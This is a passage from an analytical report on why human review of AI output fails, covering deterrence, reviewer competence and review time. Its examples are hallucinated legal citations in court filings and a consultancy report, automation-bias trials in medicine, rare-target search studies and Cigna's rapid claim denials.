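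Alberto Rodriguez, who teaches legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, reaches much the same conclusion in *Harboring No Hallucinations* (2026). Rodriguez applies a standard theory of deterrence, which holds that punishment works if it is certain, severe and swift. Rule 11 sanctions have often been none of these. In the cases Rodriguez collected, fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, although orders to pay the other side's legal costs went as high as $85,567.75.

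The theory assumes that a lawyer weighs the cost of checking against the likely penalty. Checking is then worthwhile if it costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance that skipping the check leads to one. Suppose an hour's checking costs $300 and the penalty is $3,000, the median of the dollar amounts that Vaquill found for American lawyers. Checking is worthwhile only if skipping it carries more than a 10% chance of a penalty.

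The actual risk may be much lower, because a penalty requires the AI to invent a citation, someone to catch it, and the judge to order a payment. This estimate uses 12% for the first, as in the calculation for the better ChatGPT model, and a guess of 50% for the second. For the third, Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of 587 entries, or 27%. Multiplying the three gives a risk of about 1.6%, which makes the expected penalty about $49. The penalty would have to be around $18,500 for the check to pay for itself.

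Real lawyers also fear losing clients, and a public reprimand can do more damage than any of these fines, which supports Manasco's choice of sanction. But the calculation shows how someone could know about the penalties and still find it financially worthwhile not to check. Other lawyers make no such calculation because it never occurs to them that a citation might be fake, and a bigger fine will not change their behaviour.

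Punishment is also uncertain because courts disagree about when to impose it. Most federal appeals courts ask whether the lawyer behaved reasonably, but the Second Circuit, whose rule bound Castel in *Mata*, requires bad faith when the judge raises the matter. Rodriguez describes how this rule protected a lawyer for Michael Cohen. The lawyer had cited three fake cases that Cohen supplied, but the judge found at most "extreme carelessness" and so could not impose sanctions. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, two Seventh Circuit judges only reminded a lawyer to take care, although their dissenting colleague described "an astonishing number" of wrong and even hallucinated citations.

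Rodriguez would amend Rule 11 to judge every lawyer by the standard of reasonableness and to make it easier for opponents to recover their costs. The rule now lets lawyers escape sanctions by withdrawing a filing within 21 days, and he would end that for fake cases. These changes would make punishment more certain and would probably help. But the withdrawal period gives lawyers a reason to correct a mistake quickly, and removing it might tempt some of them to defend a fake case, as Schwartz and LoDuca did.

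Whether sanctions have failed is less clear than Manasco and Rodriguez suggest. Both infer failure from the number of cases, which leaves out lawyers who began checking citations after reading about *Mata*. That number also grew while many more lawyers were starting to use AI. In late 2025 Charlotin was recording five or six cases a day, up from two or three in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

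The quarterly count has since fallen. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools and does not think that hallucinations are a major problem in court. Fear of sanctions could also have contributed, and the latest figures may rise as more decisions come to light. Neither the earlier growth nor the recent decline proves whether punishment works.

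### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

All these failures come from courts, where an opponent has good reason to look for mistakes. Government reports have no such opponent. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, so the review was itself a kind of human check on automated decisions. The department had commissioned it from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000.

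Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report attributed a nonexistent book to one of his colleagues. It contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed in it that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

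Most of the argument's premises also hold for Deloitte's report. Deloitte was selling its expertise, it could delete any reference, and a search of a library catalogue would have exposed the invented book. It had a contract and a reputation to protect, though it faced nothing quite like Rule 11. The department's officials also had a chance to check the report before publishing it. So the pattern isn't limited to litigation or to lawyers working alone.

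It is still only one case, and it came to light because a reader happened to know the supposed author's work. A consultancy report on an obscure subject might never reach such a reader, so publicly known examples probably understate the problem outside courts by more than Charlotin's database understates it in courts. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) describes another case, from a different large consultancy.

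Government lawyers have made the same mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a guest post on an Irish political blog, quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the report. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search, as Quesada's probably did.

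### From citations to harder judgments

Step 6 of the argument assumes that people who fail an easy check will do worse at a difficult one. That would follow if they had failed for lack of ability, but not if they never tried. A radiologist has to look at the scan to do the job, whereas a lawyer can finish a brief without opening any of the cases it cites. Harder work might also hold a reviewer's attention better than looking up page numbers.

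Under the deterrence calculation, neglect could still get worse as review gets harder. Reading a benefits claimant's payslips takes longer than looking up a case. A skipped check is also less likely to be caught, because a wrong refusal looks much like a right one and contains no fake source for a stranger to discover. A caseworker who weighed only these two things would have more reason to skip the check than Reeves did. This account of incentives is plausible, but a list of fake cases cannot confirm it.

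Liu and colleagues tested software on errors of varying subtlety, so their results do not supply the missing evidence about human review. The system that was best at finding errors, built on GPT-5, caught more than 80% of nonexistent cases but only 53% of wrong page references. Many of the page numbers it missed were absent from the free databases it could search. This suggests that a check gets harder when the reviewer lacks the right material, which is probably true of people as well.

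Evidence about difficult review has to come from people who are actually reviewing. Unlike LoDuca, who didn't look at his cases, the radiologists in the mammogram experiment looked at the images, and the AI's wrong suggestions still misled them. A benefits officer could fail by never opening the file, or by reading it and trusting the recommendation over the payslips. Fake citations are good evidence that some reviewers don't check at all, but we can learn very little from them about reviewers who check and are still misled.

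## Competence to check AI output

A reviewer who examines an AI output needs the competence to find its errors. The AI Act does not define that competence, but in practice it covers knowledge of the subject, knowledge of how the tool fails, and skill in checking. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a tax lawyer who knows the tax cases thoroughly may not know that a chatbot can invent one, and a law librarian who can quickly find any published decision may be unable to tell whether it supports an argument about tax.

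### Which part was missing

The lawyers in the earlier cases had different gaps.

| Lawyer | Subject | How the tool fails | Checking procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz (*Mata*) | Outside his usual field | Did not know a chatbot could invent cases | Searched for a case, found nothing, and believed the chatbot |
| Quesada (*Oneto*) | No sign of a gap | Did not realise he had used AI | Had a routine but did not apply it |
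| Cervantes (*Hill*) | No sign of a gap | Using the tool for the first time | Relied on a paralegal's check, which missed a citation |
| Reeves (*Johnson*) | No sign of a gap | His firm had warned him | Did not check |

A lack of competence does not explain what Reeves did, so another course would probably not have helped him. Training is more likely to help people who would have checked if they had known of the danger.

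In June 2026, three years after *Mata*, one of four American lawyers fined over invented cases said they had not known that AI could make cases up, according to a New York Times report carried by Toyo Keizai Online (*裁判でAIを使ったアメリカの弁護士4人に｢罰金｣処分*, 2026).

Competence also requires more than knowing that chatbots invent cases, because different tools fail in different ways. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier test of commercial research products that search a legal database before they answer. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although some of their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. A lawyer who has learned to distrust ChatGPT may check the output of these products less carefully.

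Lawyers can also introduce errors when they use AI for editing rather than research. In a February 2026 court memorandum quoted by Midwest Frontier AI, a lawyer explained that they had used AI to help keep a brief within its word limit and "did not notice that AI had intuitively made changes to the brief". The lawyer then had to check the quotations against their sources by hand. Anyone who uses a language model to shorten a document needs to know that it may also reword quotations.

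### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

Sullivan & Cromwell is among the most prestigious law firms on Wall Street and has more than 900 lawyers. In April 2026 it represented liquidators appointed by authorities in the British Virgin Islands to oversee assets of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. US prosecutors had charged the group's founder with running a global scam operation. On 9 April the firm filed an emergency motion in the Manhattan bankruptcy court, asking for orders without prior notice to the other side.

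Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented the Prince Group, found errors in the motion and identified some of them in a public filing. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, learned of the problem on Thursday 16 April. He phoned Boies Schiller the next day to thank them and apologise, and wrote to the chief judge, Martin Glenn, on Saturday. In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations and attached a three-page list of corrections, which also covered clerical errors in other filings.

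Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us'* (2026) counted roughly 40 corrections of errors that included wrong volume and page numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cited cases. A New York Times report, carried by The Star as *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), said a number of the errors seemed to be imagined passages from real cases. One correction changes the citation of *In re Soundview Elite* from volume 503 of the bankruptcy reports to volume 543, and the year from 2014 to 2016. Another changes the wording of a quotation from *Hausler v. JPMorgan Chase*, an appeals court decision about frozen assets.

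The firm's lawyers could not use generative AI until they had completed two training modules, and the firm tracked who had done so. In the training, the firm covered invented cases, misinterpreted authorities and inaccurate quotations, and told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every AI answer and citation independently. According to Dietderich, whoever prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy. The firm's general citation review also missed the AI errors, along with others that seemed to be at least partly human mistakes.

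It is hard to blame ignorance of the law or of AI if the people who used the tool had taken the training. Dietderich did not name them or the AI program (Reuters, in Carrier Management, 2026). The short time available for an emergency motion may also have contributed.

The failed review is more troubling, because a second person's check is supposed to catch the first person's carelessness. Dietderich did not say how the review worked or whether the reviewers knew the draft contained AI text. If they did not know, they may have been looking for the errors people usually make, such as a mistyped page number. Few lawyers invent a quotation from a real case, so a reviewer who expects human errors might check the reference but not the quoted words.

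Lat recalls in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* that Boies Schiller, which caught the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, had filed AI errors itself the year before and later missed some in a filing by another firm on its own side. Its lawyers were probably no more skilled when they read Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, but they had a strong reason to look for mistakes in it.

### Why real cases are harder to check

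Reviewers need more competence to catch errors about real cases than to catch invented cases. In the Pennsylvania lawsuit *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer cited the 2007 decision *Blackwell v. Eskin* as emphasising that plaintiffs must prove the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The decision exists, but Liu and colleagues report that it contains nothing on that point.

A database search would find *Blackwell*, so the citation would look sound. Someone who read the decision would notice the problem only if they knew what counts as a ruling. Judges often set out an argument before rejecting it, or comment on questions they don't have to decide. An untrained reader could find a sentence that seems to support the citation and mistake it for the court's conclusion.

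A false description of a ruling can differ from an accurate one by only a few words. To test AI checkers, Liu and colleagues altered descriptions of real rulings. They changed one sentence from a conclusion that "these rules" could not support a claim for retaliatory dismissal to the far broader statement that no private policies could support such a claim under Kansas law. Someone who knows employment law would notice the change in meaning, but a careful proofreader might miss it.

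Software can do part of this work. The GPT-5 system in these tests caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented rulings, but only about 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. A system using Claude Opus 4.8 was right about 76% of the time when it flagged a passage, but it found only 63% of the errors. Newer models may do better on both counts, but until they do much better, someone who understands the law has to separate the real errors from the false alarms.

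A lawyer who doesn't understand what is wrong with a citation can fail to correct it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The lawyer had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

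Detecting some errors requires knowledge of the particular dispute. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations*, a lawyer describes receiving an opponent's brief in which every case was real and the citations were accurate. But the brief relied on a lawyer's declaration that did not exist and on arguments from a confidential memo to the client. An outside expert on the law could have approved every citation without noticing either problem.

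### Experiments on training and expertise

The most direct evidence about trained reviewers comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

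Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Doctors' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

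The trial does not prove that the training was useless, because every participant had taken the course and untrained doctors might have done worse. Nobody worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. Still, the result weakens the case for accepting a course certificate as proof of competence, since 20 hours is far more training than most reviewers are likely to get. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions other work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI support when they have had AI training, but getting more out of a tool is a different skill from catching its mistakes.

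The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to help doctors during the task. It gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, though the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9.

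This suggests that telling reviewers where to look can work better than general warnings. Since the doctors received all the cues together, the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If all three make the same mistake as the first, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and has even less reason to question it.

Evidence on expertise is more favourable but still mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the older mammography experiment, accuracy after a wrong suggestion fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong.

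*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on identification tasks. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy task, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Neither a background in AI nor performance in the practice rounds made a significant difference. The cadets differ from the public in many ways, including how the academy selects them, so it is hard to say why they did better.

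*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that doctors resisted wrong AI explanations better than lay people did, but deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. A checking procedure can deal with this by requiring reviewers to record their own view before seeing the AI's answer, which takes time but needs no extra knowledge.

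Some failures to correct errors have little to do with competence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. A reviewer can know or strongly suspect that an answer is wrong and still leave it because fixing it takes effort.

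No comparable trial seems to have asked practising lawyers to look for planted citation errors. In the nearest evidence, which concerns law students, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found that work done with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources before answering, contained no more hallucinations than work done without it. That may reflect the tool more than the students' ability to check.

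*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. Encountering a fake case may be a better lesson than hearing about one, but students who check more will also find more fakes, so the survey can't show which came first. The checking was also self-reported, and people tend to overstate how diligent they are.

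### Whether relying on AI erodes the skill

Oversight would become harder if using AI gradually made people worse at the work they have to check. Bainbridge raised an earlier version of this worry, that automation leaves people with less practice. A reviewer who no longer does legal research might eventually be unable to tell good research from bad.

The strongest sign of such a loss also comes from medicine. Harvey (2025), in *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, reports on a study in the Lancet group of journals in which experienced doctors who had used AI to help spot colon cancer became worse at finding it without the AI. Oversight needs a similar skill, because a doctor has to examine the colon independently to notice what the AI has missed. It is less clear whether the doctors had lost the ability to spot cancer or the habit of looking carefully. Doctors used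 to being prompted by AI may pay less attention without it, and a few weeks of unaided work might restore their attention.

People can also learn a machine's mistakes. Vicente and colleagues (2025) had 86 medical students classify simulated tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Some had help from an AI that consistently misclassified one type of sample but was accurate on the rest. After the AI was taken away, those students still made more errors on that type than students who had never had help. A new caseworker who learns the job from a system's recommendations could likewise come to see its errors as correct answers, and would then oversee it poorly.

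In a randomised study at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students summarised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, students who used AI for the summary did 50% to 70% better on it, and they also did better on the next task, which everyone did without AI. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, attributed this to a stronger understanding of the law involved.

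This is good evidence that using AI need not stop people from thinking. But the students only applied what they had learned about one legal problem to the next step of the same problem. The study did not follow them through months of relying on AI, when we would expect a skill to fade.

The last task, in which all the students used AI to revise their memos, is more relevant to oversight. Weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Evidently, some students who had written a good analysis accepted changes that damaged it. Chance may explain part of this, since an unusually good draft will tend to score closer to the average the next time. Still, students who knew enough to write a strong memo did not reliably reject bad revisions.

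There is much less evidence that lawyers are already losing their judgment. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes a consultancy report, based on interviews with 16 senior figures at commercial law firms, that found dependence on AI was impairing professional judgment, especially among junior lawyers. The interviewees' worries deserve attention, but senior lawyers have long complained about junior ones, and the consultancy did not test the junior lawyers' judgment.

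Above the Law suggests that lawyers edit a draft more lightly when it already looks finished. That could explain the Sullivan & Cromwell filing even if no one had lost any skill.

### What a rule could require

The simplest competence rule is to require a qualification, which an inspector can confirm from a register. This helps because a misrepresented ruling is hard to spot without legal training. But every sanctioned lawyer had a licence, and Schwartz was licensed to practise in far more areas of law than he knew. A useful requirement would have to match the reviewer's experience to the kind of output, so that someone who decides housing claims doesn't oversee a system for disability claims.

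Training is almost as easy to record, which is why legislators like it. The EU's weakened AI literacy duty asks organisations for little more than support for learning. Sullivan & Cromwell could document its training in detail, and the doctors in Pakistan had done 20 hours. A lawyer who has never heard of hallucinations obviously needs some training, but these examples show that a record of attendance is weak evidence that someone can catch an error.

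A rule could instead require reviewers to demonstrate how many errors they catch, for example in a test with planted errors. It would also need to count false alarms. If 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who rejects all 100 catches every error but also rejects 90 correct outputs. The results should also separate easy errors from hard ones. Suppose a test contains ten invented cases and ten misrepresented ones. A reviewer who finds all the invented cases but only two of the misrepresented ones scores 60%, and that score doesn't show that they missed most of the errors a database search can't find.

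The right pass mark for a reviewer also depends on the tool. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 1% of all cases will still be wrong after review. With a system that is wrong in 20% of cases, the same reviewer would miss errors in 4%. A reviewer who passed with one version of a tool might therefore need retesting after an update, particularly if the new version makes different kinds of mistakes.

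Even a good test measures what people can do when they know they are being tested. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers would probably have passed one. Errors are rarer in ordinary work than in a test, and attention tends to slip. A demonstrated rate of catching errors is best treated as a minimum requirement for the job. It rules out people who can't do the check but doesn't ensure that the others will do it.

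Some American regulators would regulate the accuracy of filings and leave signers responsible for their own competence. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would have signers represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The word "holdings", which Florida's wording lacks, is useful because it refers to what a court decided. Signers could not responsibly make that representation unless they, or someone they relied on, had read and understood the cases.

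This works for court filings because an opponent can later show that the signer was wrong. Other decisions, such as refused benefits claims, may never get a second look, so a regulator will probably have to test the reviewers to find out whether they are competent.

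## Time to check AI output

Even a reviewer who can recognise every kind of error needs time to look for them. We can roughly estimate how long this takes for a court filing.

### What a full check costs

This example uses assumed figures. An AI-drafted brief has 30 citations. Confirming that each source exists takes two minutes, or an hour for all 30. Confirming that each source supports the point the brief cites it for takes another 15 minutes, because someone has to find the passage and read enough around it to know what the court decided. That adds 7.5 hours, for a total of 8.5 hours.

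Suppose the brief would take 20 hours to research and write without AI and 8 hours with it, a saving of 12 hours. The existence check reduces that saving to 11 hours, and doing both checks reduces it to 3.5. If AI had saved only 8 hours, both checks would take half an hour more than it had saved.

This comparison slightly overstates the time that checking adds, since a lawyer writing by hand would have read most of the cases along the way. Much of the time AI seems to save is time lawyers used to spend reading their sources, and a proper check requires them to do that reading. Hopkins makes a similar point about public bodies in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. If a tool saves ten minutes of drafting and an experienced colleague then spends fifteen minutes checking the result, the work has moved to someone else. Hopkins accepts that this may be a sensible trade,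 but wants organisations to know who is doing the extra work.

The one-hour check catches the most embarrassing errors, but it can still mislead. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that when Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his ruling in *Mata*, the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, added its text and linked the citations inside it. Both removed the text within days. But they have also occasionally linked a fake case's citation to the real case with the same volume and page number, and a hurried lawyer could mistake a working link for confirmation.

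Suppose also that each citation has a 5% chance of being wrong and that the reviewer has a 20% chance of missing each error. Each citation then has a 1% chance of being wrong after review. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 citations is still wrong is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Without review, it would be about 79%. To get it below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 97% of the errors.

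A reviewer who catches four in five errors is doing reasonably well, but would still miss a bad citation in about 26% of briefs. One bad citation in a brief is therefore weak evidence that nobody checked it, while eight are much stronger evidence. Real errors probably cluster, because one bad research session can produce several. If so, fewer than 26% of briefs would be affected, but those briefs would contain more errors on average.

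The assumed 5% is close to the 6.57% that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1. The error rate is harder to estimate for products built for legal research. The 17% to 33% range mentioned earlier comes from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which covers older versions of the products and counts queries, not citations. No comparable public test seems to cover the versions on sale in late 2026, so a firm budgeting for checks would have to measure its own tool's error rate.

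### Briefs that arrive at the last minute

Out-of-state lawyers often appear in a US federal court alongside local counsel, a lawyer admitted to that court who also signs the filings. If local counsel sees a brief only when it is nearly due, there is very little time to check it.

In a ruling reported in November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Sparing him seems humane, but if courts come to accept late delivery as an excuse, local counsel will have less reason to insist on seeing drafts earlier.

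A federal judge in Pennsylvania was less receptive to a complaint about time. *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026) involved an online retailer accused of trademark infringement. The retailer's lead lawyer was Yen-Yi Anderson of New York, and Jeffrey Goldin was local counsel. On 30 October 2025 the court set aside a default judgment against the retailer and gave it until 4 November to respond. Anderson's firm wrote a motion containing at least eight defective citations. A new law clerk had researched it, mainly with two AI tools from the company behind Lexis. Anderson said she had asked the clerk to double-check every citation, but she did not check them herself. Goldin signed and filed the motion without reading the cases.

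Anderson complained that she had "just three business days", which included Halloween and Election Day, and that she also had duties as a parent. Kearney answered that the dispute had begun in July and that the retailer had contacted her firm in mid-October, so the lawyers did not have to learn the case from scratch. Under the figures assumed above, fully checking a 30-citation brief would have taken about one of the three days.

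Anderson's actions when she had more time also count against her explanation. On 18 November, the opposing lawyers pointed out a false quotation. The same day, her firm discovered that the clerk had used AI in two other cases without disclosing it. Anderson filed another brief a week later and corrected nothing. After Kearney demanded an explanation, the firm ran the clerk's account of the citations through AI detectors, but nothing in Anderson's response showed that she had read the cases even then.

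Kearney ordered Anderson to pay $4,000 from her own money, citing "insufficient planning" among other failings. Goldin paid nothing, because he had accepted responsibility and changed his practice. Anderson's firm must now send him every draft at least 48 hours before the deadline, with copies of all the authorities. Goldin admitted that some of the cited cases were real but did not support the argument, so the one-hour check alone would not have protected him.

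In a Kansas case a week later, lawyers failed to ask for time they could probably have had. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers had signed two briefs with false authorities from ChatGPT. David Cooper, the local counsel, received the drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full but did not check the citations because none caught his attention. Only one of the cases the judge listed was wholly invented. Most of the other errors were false quotations from real decisions or false descriptions of them, which are hard to notice when reading only the brief.

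Sandeep Seth, who had used ChatGPT, was caring for his dying mother and aunt at the time. The judge was sympathetic but said Seth could have asked one of his colleagues for help or asked the court for an extension, for which he "certainly" had good cause. Apparently none of the lawyers discussed an extension. The judge fined Seth $5,000 and removed him from the case.

An ordinary workload can also create pressure. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Judge Choe-Groves describes a lawyer who used AI to ease the load on his smaller firm. He edited the draft by jumping between sections, never read the finished brief through, and missed a page that contradicted his client's position. The judge imposed no sanction in August 2026, largely because the lawyer had owned up quickly, but the other side had already spent time answering arguments that he then withdrew.

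Checking early doesn't replace that last reading. Hopkins cites a Florida lawyer who said he had found the fabricated authorities in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected one reached the court.

### Why better tools can make checking worse

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears, so checking AI output may not get easier as AI makes fewer mistakes.

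In a typical experiment, people look at images and decide whether each contains a target. When the target appears in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Professionals are also prone to missing rare targets, and the targets they look for are often far rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the example of mammography in North America, where about three or four women in every 1,000 screened have breast cancer.

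People may miss rare targets because they give up the search sooner when they expect to find nothing, or because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 participants' searches when the target appeared 10% and 50% of the time, and concluded that lapses of attention were the main reason people missed the rare targets.

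Extra time alone does not seem to solve the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that earlier attempts did not eliminate the effect, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

Planting extra targets worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary images. When the researchers added 50 images with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images without raising more false alarms. A later experiment with eye tracking suggested that the students directed their attention better rather than inspecting more of each image.

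The method has two drawbacks. Adding 50 images for every 250 real ones increases the work by a fifth. The planted targets also have to resemble the real ones, since students looking for two different letters improved most on the letter that the researchers planted more often. If the same holds for documents, planting invented cases in a lawyer's work would do little to help the lawyer notice a real case that the brief misdescribes.

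The 30-citation brief shows how much this effect could matter. Suppose a better tool cuts the share of wrong citations from 5% to 1%, and the reviewer, who now seldom finds an error, misses 40% of them instead of 20%.

| Citations wrong before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Chance that at least one error survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All (no check) | 79% |
| 5% | 20% | 26% |
| 1% | All (no check) | 26% |
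| 1% | 40% | 11% |
| 1% | 20% | 6% |

The better tool still produces safer briefs, but the reviewer's lapses almost double the remaining risk, from 6% to 11%. Even the inattentive check more than halves the risk, but a firm might be tempted to stop checking because the better tool with no check is exactly as safe as the old tool with a fairly good check.

These experiments may not apply equally to both kinds of citation check. Looking up all 30 citations in a database is a routine with a definite answer, so it doesn't depend on noticing anything. When errors are rare, people are more likely to stop doing the lookups after months of finding nothing. Reading a decision to see whether it supports an argument depends much more on attention, so the experiments probably apply better to it. Nobody seems to have measured how well lawyers check citations as errors become rarer.

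Some evidence comes from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which studied people who label data for AI systems that detect rare events. The labellers missed targets more often as targets became rarer. In one test, where 10% of cases contained targets, they missed over half of the targets. Pooling several people's answers usually helped, but not in that test, because the majority answer is wrong whenever most people miss a target.

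Reviewers can also spend their time on the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident in their work but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A lawyer makes a similar mistake by confirming 30 case names and then feeling reassured about what the cases decided.

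### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known example of very short reviews comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that software at the insurer Cigna compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna would pay for, and flagged mismatches. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

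At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, so the doctors could not have studied the patients' records in the time recorded.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software did a simple comparison of codes, which sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said nobody was denied care, because the review took place after treatment.

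This reply is partly persuasive, since comparing two codes may take no more than a second and the software was far simpler than a modern language model. But in that case the doctor's approval adds almost nothing, and Cigna could not fairly present it as a medical review. If a refusal did need medical judgment, 1.2 seconds was far too short. Either way, patients who had already been treated could be left with a bill.

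### Spending time where the risk is

Reviewers don't have to spend the same time on everything. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a randomised trial of breast cancer screening among about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, AI gave every mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

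The radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, and did not raise more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that they also had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

Sorting the scans may have helped with the problem of rare targets, because cancers are more common among the scans that get a second reading. The radiologists could also see the risk scores, and marks on suspicious areas of the riskier scans, so it's unclear from the trial how much of the improvement came from the way they divided their time. Cigna's software had also selected cases for doctors, but those were cases to refuse. In Sweden a radiologist still read every scan, including those the AI rated safe.

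That remaining review is important because AI does not flag every error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated using AI to find payment errors in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target, and adding ordinary review raised the number to 25. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, the figures were 21 and 27, because there were some kinds of error it could not detect.

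A lawyer could divide the work on a brief in the same way. They might spend an hour looking up all 30 citations, 2.5 hours reading the ten cases on which the argument depends, and 1.25 hours reading five of the other 20, chosen at random. That comes to 4.75 hours instead of 8.5. Some errors in the less important citations would survive, and a court rule that requires accuracy would still apply to them, so this plan suits an internal review better than a signed filing.

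### How a rule could specify time

According to Hopkins, under UK government guidance, meaningful oversight depends on reviewers having enough expertise, time and authority. This is more explicit about time than the AI Act's "necessary support", but inspectors still have no measurable standard for "enough".

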